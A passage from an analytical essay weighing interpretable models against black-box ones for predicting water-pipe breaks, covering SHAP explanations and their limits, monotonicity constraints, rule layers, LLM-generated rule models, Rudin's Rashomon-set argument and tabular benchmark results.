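Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would add much. If a second algorithm describes what the first is doing, people need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a three-rule list, because the engineer can read the calculation itself without a second algorithm.

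They limit their conclusion by noting that a doctor can be justified in believing a prediction without being justified in acting on it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. Similarly, a reliable forecast that a water main will break does not settle whether to dig up a hospital's only access road this year. Someone still has to weigh the break against the disruption, and can do so without knowing how the model produced the forecast.

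The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the demand for interpretability confuses a means with an end. She says the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as justified beliefs or fair treatment. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how Krishnan addresses each of these aims. Krishnan appeals to reliability for justification, and would assess fairness by comparing a system's decisions across groups, which requires only the outputs. A utility worried that poorer districts get fewer inspections can count the inspections and failures in each district. Krishnan thinks people who have to combine a model's output with their own judgement need to know only which inputs the model considered.

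Buijsman doubts that this last suggestion would work, since people who see rankings of a model's inputs have generally made no better use of the model. Krishnan's broader point still holds, but a utility that replaces one readable model with a reliability programme, a fairness count and a guide to the inputs needs staff to run all three.

In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make the related proposal that understanding why a decision is correct serves the people affected better than seeing how an algorithm works. This suits infrastructure well, because a physical inspection can often justify the decision. If a crew inspects pipe 417 and finds the wall half corroded, the corrosion justifies replacing it, and the residents don't need an explanation of the boosted trees. Residents whose pipe was never on the inspection list can't be given a similar justification.

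### The opacity of human experts

Defenders of black boxes often add that human experts are just as opaque. A veteran engineer may say that a main "is about to go" and be right more often than chance, yet be unable to say which past repairs taught her to recognize the signs. John Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are frequently mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Defenders argue that a utility that acts on the engineer's hunch applies a double standard if it rejects a better-tested model because its output can't be explained. Durán and Jongsma use the same reasoning to answer the claim that doctors can't take responsibility for results they don't understand. Doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few could explain how one works.

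The comparison is fair where the alternative to the model is an unaided expert. It is less useful for choosing between two models because, as Hatherley and colleagues point out, interpretable systems may still have advantages over both the black box and the expert. The engineer also differs from the model in that her colleagues can question her and check whether her stated reasons hold for the pipe in question, even if those reasons are partly invented. She covers only one district, whereas a fault in the model affects the whole city at once. However, a utility can run the model on ten years of old records in an afternoon and count its mistakes. It can rarely do this with a person, so the double standard may favour experts whom nobody has tested.

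### What one more prevented break is worth

In the invented network of 1,000 pipes, the boosted trees catch ten of the year's 20 breaks and the rule list catches nine. If each prevented break saves $200,000 (also an invented figure) in repairs, flood damage and lost water, the boosted trees save $2 million a year and the rule list saves $1.8 million. A utility that chooses the rule list gives up $200,000 a year in savings to have a model it can read. In a network 50 times the size with the same rates, the difference is 50 breaks and $10 million a year.

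Supporters of the rules can argue that engineers will improve a list they understand, but the engineers' local knowledge would have to be far better than chance to close the gap with the boosted trees. The rules leave 900 pipes uninspected, of which 11 will break, or about one in 82. An engineer who removed sound pipes from the list and replaced them at random would need about 82 swaps to catch one more break, and the list has only 100 places. Engineers might also apply some of their local knowledge to the black box's list.

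Counting breaks can still mislead, because some breaks cost more than others. If the rules catch a break in a large main beside a hospital and the boosted trees instead catch two in small side-street mains, the trees are more accurate by count but may save less money. In his reply to Breiman, Hoadley wrote that analysts tend to train models to minimise errors, when a client whose fraud team can check 0.5% of transactions may want the most dollars saved from that 0.5%. A utility that chooses by performance should likewise score each model on the damage it would have prevented within the inspection budget.

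### How collision-avoidance rules outgrew their readers

A rule list is readable only if the problem can be handled with a short one. In aircraft collision avoidance, the rules became hard to read. Collision avoidance is an operational task rather than a planning one, so nobody reads the logic in flight, but engineers had to read it whenever they revised it.

An engineer could read any one rule in TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the early 1990s, and still not know how the whole system would behave. TCAS picks up transponder signals from nearby aircraft and estimates the time until the closest approach. If that time falls below a threshold, between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft will pass too close in height, it instructs the pilot to climb or descend. That rule is easy to follow, but the designers also needed conditions for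 aircraft about to level off, for coordinating the instructions to two crews, and for reversing an instruction when the other aircraft did something unexpected. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the other crew was descending as TCAS instructed. TCAS did not reverse either instruction, and a revised version in 2008 improved the reversal logic. Each such repair had to work alongside all the existing thresholds and exceptions.

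For the successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory stopped writing the rules by hand. They specified how aircraft are likely to move, in probabilities, and how bad each outcome would be: very bad for a near collision, slightly bad for an alert. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and finds the lowest expected cost J for every situation s:

J(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

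Here a is a possible instruction (including none), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum runs over every possible s′, and the computer has already worked out J(s′) for each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If saying nothing carries a 2% risk of a near collision and an instruction to climb carries 0.1%, the expected costs are 0.02 and 0.011, so the best choice is to climb. If the risk of saying nothing is only 1%, its expected cost falls to 0.01, and saying nothing becomes the best choice. The results are stored in large tables of numbers, and the aircraft's computer looks up the current situation in them.

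In simulations based on recorded air traffic, ACAS X led to fewer near collisions and gave fewer alerts than TCAS. Nobody can read its tables as a whole, but people can read the list of costs and argue about whether a needless alert is a hundredth as bad as a near collision. That may be a better use of their time than arguing about thresholds. Researchers have also checked an early version of the tables against mathematical proofs of which instructions are safe, and found situations where the two did not match.

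The lesson applies only partly to pipes. Designers could simulate vast numbers of encounters because the motion of two aircraft is well understood, but a utility has no such simulator for its buried network and must rely on the breaks it has had. A list of three rules and a default is also far simpler than TCAS. The comparison is more relevant to a utility that has added an exception to its rule list every year for two decades.

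### What testing leaves uncertain

A test shows how accurate a model is only under conditions like those tested. The statistician David Cox, who also replied to Breiman, accepted that a purely empirical model may be best for short-term work such as real-time flood forecasting. But he wrote that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike their data, and that these predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and thought that when data are too sparse and a policy decision cannot wait, analysts should combine the data they have with scientific knowledge. A 25-year master plan that has to allow for new pipe materials and drier soils is closer to predicting for unfamiliar conditions than to flood forecasting, though it remains to be shown that readable models perform better there.

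Models are also hard to compare on rare events. Suppose that in a typical year the boosted trees catch two breaks that the rules miss, and the rules catch one that the trees miss. At that rate, the utility would need about 230 breaks, or more than eleven years of records, before a standard statistical test could rule out luck as the reason for the trees' lead. It has to pick a model in the meantime, and if accuracy is all it has to judge by, it should pick the one that is ahead. But other considerations easily outweigh a lead that small and uncertain.

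Records of disasters are even scarcer. If a city has had three catastrophic failures and a model ranked all three pipes near the top, its true capture rate for such failures could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule list could not be tested any better. Its advantage is that engineers can compare each rule with what they know about metal and soil. London would warn them not to rely too heavily on this, because plausible theories have misled experts before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

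Finally, a more accurate model does not always lead people to make more accurate decisions. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine when it undermines either a model's ability to generalise or the joint decisions of clinician and machine. Hatherley and colleagues, who focus on the joint decisions, argue that clinicians may ignore a system they cannot interpret, or misapply its results, so patients could be better off with a slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand. Greater accuracy can even make people careless, and Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate aid than with a 75% accurate one. He concedes, however, that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, its outcomes give no reason to reject it. The invented utility would therefore need to compare how many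 breaks its crews prevent with each list. If they prevent ten a year with the boosted trees and nine with the rules, the case for the rules has to rest on something other than preventing breaks.

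## The case for explaining or constraining a black box

A utility that prefers the boosted trees because they help prevent one more break can still try to give its engineers ways to check and control them. It can compute an explanation for each score, train the model under constraints that rule out certain behaviour, or override the ranking with a few plain rules. It can also use a powerful model to build or choose a readable one. Supporters of this middle position hope to keep most of the accuracy while understanding the model well enough to catch mistakes.

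### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The best-known explanations are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They adapt a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses it to divide the difference between one pipe's predicted risk and the average prediction among the model's inputs.

Suppose a model has two inputs, a pipe's age and its soil. The model's average prediction across all pipes is 0.02, which serves as the estimate when neither input is known. For one pipe, knowing only the age raises the estimate to 0.05, knowing only the soil raises it to 0.04, and knowing both raises it to 0.10. The credit given to age depends on whether age is added before or after soil, so the method averages over both orders.

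| Order | Added by age | Added by soil |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then soil | 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Soil first, then age | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 | 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The two values sum to 0.08, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.10. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) gives the general rule that the values for any case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction on the training data. When a model predicts a yes-or-no event, the values usually add up in log-odds, so an engineer can't read them directly as percentage points.

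With more inputs, the value for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set J of the other inputs, and v(J) is the average prediction when only the inputs in J are known. For each of thirteen inputs, the sum covers 4,096 such sets. A shortcut called TreeSHAP makes the calculation fast for boosted trees, while neural networks generally need a slower method based on sampling.

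The usual version of SHAP treats an input as unknown by replacing it with values from other pipes and averaging the model's outputs. This can combine a cast-iron main from 1931 with the joints of a plastic pipe from 2005. The training data contained no such pipe, so the model's output for it could be anything, but SHAP still includes that output in the average.

### What an engineer cannot conclude from the values

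In the example, age alone adds 0.03 and soil alone adds 0.02, so the remaining 0.03 appears only when the two are combined. SHAP splits this joint effect equally between them, so nobody can detect it from the Shapley values. A second model with no joint effect might predict 0.065 from age alone, 0.055 from soil alone and 0.10 from both. It would give the pipe the same score and the same two Shapley values. For pipes of that age across all soils, however, the first model predicts 0.05 on average and the second predicts 0.065. An engineer therefore cannot use the explanation to work out the risk of an equally old pipe in milder soil.

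Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that the SHAP values of one case are informative for decision trees of limited depth. For trees of unlimited depth they are not, even if any finite number of cases is explained. The theorem concerns single trees, so it doesn't cover boosted trees directly. But a hundred trees, each three questions deep, are equivalent to one tree that may be 300 questions deep, which is a very loose limit.

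Like other importance scores, SHAP values cannot identify causes. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) altered diabetes records so that age had no statistical relation to the disease, then trained a model on them. SHAP still gave age some importance, because changing age changed the model's output. That score may describe the model fairly, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a fact about diabetes.

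### Explaining the risk to power lines in South Australia

Utilities are already adopting these explanations. *The Art of Resilient Substation Design for 500 Year Storm Events* (2026) recommends them so that a utility choosing which substations to protect can defend its flood-risk ranking asset by asset. Sokolovsky, Merai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Geospatial Machine Learning for Power-Line Asset Risk*, describe a working example at SA Power Networks, an electricity distributor in South Australia. They trained one boosted-tree model to predict faults caused by vegetation and another to predict faults caused by lightning, to help the company decide where to inspect, trim vegetation or strengthen equipment. Each model has 700 trees of up to four questions and uses 13 inputs, including terrain, satellite measurements of greenness, and distance to water and buildings.

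According to the SHAP values, the vegetation model relied most on voltage, distance to water and whether a tree overhung the line. Sokolovsky and colleagues found this plausible, since eucalyptus trees near water grow well and drop branches. They attributed the higher predicted risk for city lines to rules that restrict tree trimming there. They concluded that the models capture plausible physical mechanisms and not just statistical artefacts.

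SHAP cannot support that conclusion. It can show that the model uses distance to water, but the eucalyptus explanation came from people who already knew the network. If country lines had shown the higher risk, a planner could have explained that too, by pointing to denser trees and longer spans. The greenness measurements also cover only the most recent year available, while the fault records cover five years, so some of the measurements probably postdate the faults they are supposed to predict. A list of important inputs would not reveal this problem.

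Sokolovsky and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone, and no planner in the study used them to choose a line or correct a mistake. They also did not compare boosted trees with a readable model. They did not hold back a later period or a separate region for testing, and they acknowledge that their accuracy figures may be optimistic as a result. They did show that a utility can produce these explanations across a large network at little extra cost.

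### Why Rudin rejects such explanations

Rudin thinks that any explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads people the other 10% of the time, and they cannot tell which cases those are. In Rudin's view, they then have no reason to trust the explanation or the black box they hoped to understand through it.

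Ninety per cent agreement can be even weaker than it sounds. The boosted trees in the invented network select 100 of 1,000 pipes for inspection. A stand-in that never recommended an inspection would agree with them on the other 900 pipes, or 90%, but miss all 100 that they selected.

Even two models that agree closely may use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores. The formula included race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula that includes race can imitate a model that ignores it. Rudin suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" so that nobody mistakes them for descriptions of how the model works.

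Rawal and colleagues found the same difficulty when they repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings. Outsiders cannot query Amazon's system at will, so auditors train a stand-in on its published rankings and explain that instead. Five stand-ins were right between 69% and 72% of the time. For the one from the original audit, SHAP ranked whether the product was an Amazon brand as the most important input, followed by its reviews. SHAP ranked the inputs differently for a second stand-in of the same type and accuracy but with different settings. Amazon could therefore dispute the audit by blaming the choice of stand-in. Rawal and colleagues are promoting their own alternative to SHAP, but the disagreement between stand-ins does not depend on it.

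A controlled example illustrates how large the differences can be. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four independent inputs, trained several models that predicted the scores with low error, and calculated SHAP values for each model. The table gives the average size of each input's contribution, in points.

| Input | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Convolutional neural network |
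|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit enquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Length of credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Share of credit used | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Late payments | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 |

Two of these models reverse the order of the two weakest inputs, but all of them get the top two right, so the result is milder than Li's title suggests. Utility records are a harder case because their inputs are correlated. Old pipes tend to be iron, and iron pipes tend to be narrow, so a model can put weight on age, material or diameter and predict about equally well.

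Some infrastructure researchers explain a stand-in even when they have the original model. *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026) applies SHAP to boosted trees trained to imitate a more complicated model of next-day charger faults. The trees match that model very closely, with a fit above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This addresses the concern about 90% agreement, but overlapping inputs are still a problem. The paper leaves two measures of recent faults out of part of its analysis because they were so similar to the top-ranked input.

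Rudin's dilemma needs some adjustment for SHAP values computed directly on boosted trees. These values are exact in the sense that they always add up to the model's score, so there is no 10% of cases in which they disagree with it. But they are incomplete, because they reduce a thousand leaf values to a dozen numbers and discard the information an engineer would need to check how the model treats other pipes.

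### What defenders of explanations reply

Joshua Hatherley, who disputed London's case for accuracy in his work on interpretable medical software, has also defended post-hoc explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argues that science uses many idealisations that are useful though literally false, and that the reasons human experts give are often no more faithful. An explanation can give a doctor a working sense of how the model behaves, and in one experiment explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. Experiments disagree on whether explanations also lead to better decisions.

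The comparison with science is persuasive up to a point. An engineer can ignore friction in a calculation because she knows roughly when it matters and how large the error will be. She has no such guide to where SHAP values fail, but she may not need one if she only uses them as leads. If soil accounts for most of a pipe's score, she can check the soil map for that street. The check may uncover a bad record, and she loses an hour if the explanation is wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly proposes that researchers refine and validate explanations of single cases and use them alongside other evidence about the model.

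An explanation's value as a lead also depends on who supplies it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) limits its criticism to cases where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Since several explanations of one decision may be equally defensible, the provider can pick a convenient one, and the recipient can't prove it wrong. After a fire, a utility has a strong reason to do this when defending its decision not to inspect a line, but its own engineers have no such reason when debugging a model.

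### Guarantees built into the model

A constraint avoids these disputes because it limits what the model can do. Suppose a utility requires that predicted risk never fall as the corrosion rate rises, all else being equal. While growing each tree, the training algorithm tests ways to split the pipes into two groups, such as those corroding faster than 0.1 mm a year and the rest. It rejects a split on corrosion if the faster-corroding group would get a lower value than the other. It also limits the values further down both branches so that later splits can't reverse the order. This prevents each tree's output, and therefore the sum of the outputs, from falling as corrosion rises.

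Without the constraint, a model may well learn that more corrosion means less risk. If the utility has already replaced its worst pipes in corrosive ground, the remaining pipes there could look unusually safe. An engineer who knows about the constraint can be sure that no pipe will rank below an otherwise identical one with less corrosion. SHAP values could not support such a conclusion about every pipe in the network, and Rudin's objection doesn't apply because the constraint involves no approximation. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model's overall behaviour, and the constraint provides one.

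Monotonicity constraints can reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without them on five sets of credit records, using three software packages. He measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults above a random one who doesn't. The constraints lowered AUC by between zero and about 2.9% in relative terms, and typically by less than 0.2% on large datasets. The losses were greatest on smaller datasets with many constrained inputs, which are closer to the data of a utility with a few hundred breaks.

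Planners can also impose a constraint in the wrong direction without noticing, because it fits their engineers' common sense. In Laven's records, pipe break rates fall for decades after an early peak. A utility that forced predicted risk to rise with age would therefore be wrong about many of its pipes, even though that constraint seems as safe as forcing risk to rise with corrosion.

Constraining one input still leaves most of the model unreadable. Utilities can go further by limiting each boosted tree to a single split. The trees that split on age then combine into one curve for age, those that split on width combine into another, and an engineer can read the resulting additive model in full. However, the model loses most joint effects, including any between soil and material.

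### Rules that overrule the ranking

A rule layer adjusts the black box's recommendations without changing the model itself. In the invented network, the utility could require inspection of every pipe that has broken at least twice in the past five years, whatever its score. If 25 of the 30 such pipes are already in the boosted trees' top 100, the rule adds the other five, which replace the five lowest-ranked pipes on the list that the rule doesn't cover.

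About one in ten of the pipes on the boosted trees' list will break, and those at the bottom should break less often. Even if none of the five pipes added under this guarantee would break, the swap therefore leads to at most about half an extra break a year, which would cost $100,000 at the earlier figure of $200,000 per break. If the added pipes break as often as the group as a whole, at one in six, the swap saves the utility money.

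Anyone can check that the utility followed the rule by comparing the final list with the break records, without understanding the boosted trees. The rule protects only against dangers that someone anticipated, and it doesn't explain why the other 70 inspections were chosen. It also works better for adding pipes than for removing them, because wrongly adding a pipe wastes an inspection, while wrongly removing one could cause a flood. Each new rule makes the layer harder to follow, as the engineers who maintained TCAS discovered, so a utility should record how often each rule changes the list and delete those that never do.

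Planning researchers have paid these layers little attention. Sokolovsky and colleagues say only that their risk scores can complement conventional rule-based maintenance planning. They do not describe what happens when the two disagree.

### Powerful models that write readable ones

Black boxes can also help at the design stage and then drop out. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a program called CLIPPER that gets a language model to write rules one at a time. It shows the language model a sample of up to 100 records and asks for a single if-then rule in the form of a short piece of code. It then tests the rule on all the training records and, if the rule is good enough, gives it the weight

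α = ½ log[(p + ε) / (q + ε)]

where p is the total weight of the records with the outcome (breaks, say) that meet the rule's conditions, q is the total for the records without it, and ε is a tiny constant. A rule with p = 0.08 and q = 0.02 gets a weight of about 0.69. CLIPPER then gives more weight to the records that the rule got wrong, draws a new sample, and asks for another rule. The finished model adds the weights of whichever rules a case meets to a starting value and predicts the outcome if the total is positive. The language model plays no part in these predictions.

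On seven tabular datasets, none of them about failing assets, CLIPPER had an error rate of 22.5% after training on 1,200 examples, compared with 23.4% for an older rule-learning program given the same samples. The typical rule set had about 5 to 14 rules, depending on the settings. Part of the advantage came from the language model's background knowledge of the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of inputs and categories with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rate on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Background knowledge, such as the fact that cast iron corrodes, could help a small utility with few recorded breaks. It could also lead to a rule that is plausible in general but wrong for that city, although testing against the utility's records should catch most of these. The experiments compared CLIPPER with other interpretable methods, not with standard boosted trees,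 so they do not show that its rules can match a black box.

Other researchers are trying similar ideas:

- *Talking Trees* (2025) uses a language model to build decision trees that outperform CART's. A user can ask it in plain words to respect constraints such as risk rising with corrosion.
- *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) draws rules from a language model's general knowledge and arranges them into a tree with the help of a few examples.
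- *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a powerful model to choose which joint terms an additive model should include. Such a method could tell a builder that soil and material need a curve of their own.

The powerful models in this last approach are tabular foundation models, neural networks that have learned from huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. They take a utility's records as context and predict new cases without further training. Two recent designs keep the network and make only its final step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) turns each prediction into a weighted average of past outcomes. An engineer could see that a pipe's score comes mostly from six earlier pipes, four of which broke, and look up their work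 orders. The design performed about as well as opaque versions on 55 datasets. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses the network to find similar past cases and fits a small linear formula to them, which lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Unlike SHAP values, which describe a score after the model has computed it, the contributions in this formula produce the score.

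Rudin's objection still partly applies to both designs, because the network determines which past pipes count as similar in a way nobody can read. The linear version also gives each pipe its own formula, so knowing why pipe 417 ranks high does little to explain the ranking of pipe 418.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring distinguish between not knowing how a model came out of its training data and not knowing why it gives a particular output. Rules written by a language model remove only the second kind of ignorance. Nobody can say why the language model proposed one rule and not another, but an engineer can read the rule, test it and strike it out, as she would a colleague's suggestion. Of the four approaches, only this one escapes Rudin's objection for every pipe, because the rules are the model and so cannot misrepresent it. However, the utility no longer uses the boosted trees and loses whatever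 accuracy the rules fail to recover.

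## Whether interpretable models predict less well: theory and benchmarks

Rudin and her collaborators have a mathematical argument that a utility should lose very little accuracy when it replaces boosted trees with a readable model. The argument depends on how random the outcome is, and pipe breaks are very random. Benchmarks on hundreds of datasets now provide a partial check, showing a small gap between good additive models and boosted trees and a much larger one between additive models and tabular foundation models.

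### Why noise should favour simple models

The argument is about the Rashomon set, the collection of models that do almost as well as the best one. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to five questions deep. Let L(f) be the average error, or loss, of a model f, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε (epsilon) is the extra loss the analyst will accept. If the best tree misclassifies 8% of pipes and ε is one percentage point, every tree with an error of 9% or less belongs to the set. Some researchers make ε a share of the best loss instead. A margin of 3% would then stop at 8.24%.

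In her 2025 essay, Rudin restates an argument that she published with Semenova and Parr in 2022. It represents models as points in space, with two models close together if they make similar predictions. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as good as the best. If it is large enough to contain a ball, meaning every model within a distance δ of some complex model, and if every complex model has a simple model within δ of it, then the Rashomon set contains a simple model. Rudin's example is a wiggly curve given by a high-degree polynomial. The ball around it includes smoother curves, and if the ball is big enough, some of those are polynomials of a lower degree. A Rashomon set with room for four separate balls contains at least four good simple models.

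Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When one pipe fails and an identical one doesn't, a model's measured error varies more from one sample of records to the next. A flexible model fits this random variation and then does worse on new records. In response to the poor test results, the analyst moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models come close to the best.

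Some arithmetic on a single pipe shows how noise blurs the differences between models. Suppose the pipe has a true 10% chance of breaking, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction q and the outcome, which is 1 for a break and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is

0.10 × 0.90 + (q − 0.10)²

and no model can reduce the first term. A perfect prediction of 10% has a loss of 0.09, while a prediction of 13% has a loss of 0.0909, only 1% more. With a margin of 3% of the best loss, any prediction between about 5% and 15% is good enough. If the outcome were certain, the first term would be zero, the margin would be zero too, and only the exact prediction would qualify.

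Image recognition does not meet the noise condition, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin puts language in the same category, and thinks the dominance of huge neural networks in both fields led many researchers to expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in every field. The approximation condition is also doubtful for images, because no short list of rules about single pixels closely approximates a network that recognises chairs.

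Pipe records clearly meet the noise condition. Whether simple models can approximate complex ones on these records depends on which simple models the utility considers. For example, an additive model can capture the uneven effect of age in Laven's records, but a single weight cannot.

The argument shows that a simpler model probably exists, but that model may not be easy to read. A polynomial of degree six, for example, is simpler than one of degree nine but still hard to follow. The argument also depends heavily on the choice of loss. In the invented network of 1,000 pipes, a margin of one percentage point is ten misclassified pipes, half as many as break in a year. The empty list, which recommends no inspections and misclassifies 20 pipes, would belong to the Rashomon set unless the best model misclassified fewer than ten. For "nearly as good" to be useful to the utility, the loss would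 have to count the breaks missed within its inspection budget.

### Interpretable methods compared with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far, used 216 real datasets from a public collection. Of these, 137 were for regression, which means predicting a quantity such as breaks per mile, and 79 were for yes-or-no classification, such as whether a pipe will break. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested nine regression methods and seven classification methods, which they count as sixteen, though four methods appear in both groups. For each dataset they trained on half the records, used a quarter to tune the settings and tested on the remaining quarter, and they repeated this four times with different splits. To keep decision trees readable, they allowed at most six questions in a row, which still permits 64 leaves.

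One of the methods was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built with the technique behind boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the algorithm cycles through the inputs, fitting a shallow tree to one input at a time to correct the current errors. The algorithm can also add joint terms for pairs of inputs.

EBM ranked first in regression. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came close behind, with scores that were not significantly lower. Single decision trees and linear formulas were in the bottom group. In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them clearly. Billa and colleagues could predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would win in regression, but not in classification.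 Predicting which pipes will break is a classification problem, so a utility should try several readable methods on its own records.

The near-tie in classification fits Rudin's argument, but a rough test of the role of noise gives it less support. Billa and colleagues sorted the regression datasets by noise, which they measured by how badly the most similar record predicts each outcome. All the methods scored lower on noisier datasets, but their ranking changed little, except for one method that relies on similar records. If noise makes models interchangeable, the ranking should have become less clear. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the gaps between the methods' scores can shrink without changing their ranking.

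The results for optimal trees are also somewhat at odds with Rudin's argument. GOSDT, a program from her research group that searches for the best possible small tree, produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees than the ordinary greedy method. Its performance also depended more than that of other methods on how evenly the two outcomes were balanced, which is a concern when only 2% of pipes break. GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train, but each final training run was limited to five minutes, so this matters little for an annual plan.

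Billa and colleagues then tested the models on outcomes unlike those in the training records. For regression, they trained the models without a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest values, and tested them on that quarter. EBM, symbolic regression and a neural-network version of the additive model still ranked highest, while decision trees fell in the ranking. A tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training records, so it can't predict a break rate higher than any in those records. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the ranking remained unclear.

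The comparison included no black-box models, so it gives no measure of what interpretability costs.

### Comparisons with boosted trees and foundation models

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, does include both. It gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), the difference between two ratings determines how often one method should beat the other, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. Ratings do not show how large the differences in error are, so TabArena also reports "improvability". *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) explains this as the improvement from switching to the best model on each dataset, so lower figures are better. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the full leaderboard of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026.

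| Method | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
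| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Each of the last four entries is a blend of several tuned versions of one method, which makes it harder to interpret than a single model. Without blending, EBM's overall improvability was 21.2%.

By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, though usually by a small margin. Suppose EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on a utility's records, meaning that it ranks a pipe that breaks above one that doesn't 80% of the time. If the average classification results applied there, LightGBM's AUC would be about 0.807. With 20 breaks a year, chance alone shifts the measured AUC by several hundredths, which is more than the gap between the two models. Tuning matters about as much as the type of model. The tuned and blended EBM did slightly better than two popular boosted-tree programs with default settings, and overall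 it beat random forests, which Breiman had presented as proof that accuracy requires complexity. In predicting quantities, EBM's disadvantage was larger, and the random forest did slightly better than it.

The gap also varies widely between datasets. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a benchmark from the documentation of EBM's software package, whose developers have an interest in the result. In predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, EBM had an AUC of 0.928 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, had 0.927. On a smaller dataset of heart patients, EBM scored 0.898, logistic regression 0.895 and XGBoost 0.851. A utility with few recorded breaks may see results closer to those on the smaller dataset.

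Foundation models, which need no further training on a utility's records, are harder to match. At the same imaginary utility, TabPFN-3.5 would have an AUC of about 0.83 and LimiX-2 about 0.84. Their lead is recent. On the first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025), the top entry was a neural network trained separately on each dataset, with an improvability of 6.4%, and LightGBM was third with 8.3%. LightGBM's improvability has since doubled because better models joined the comparison and widened its gap to the best.

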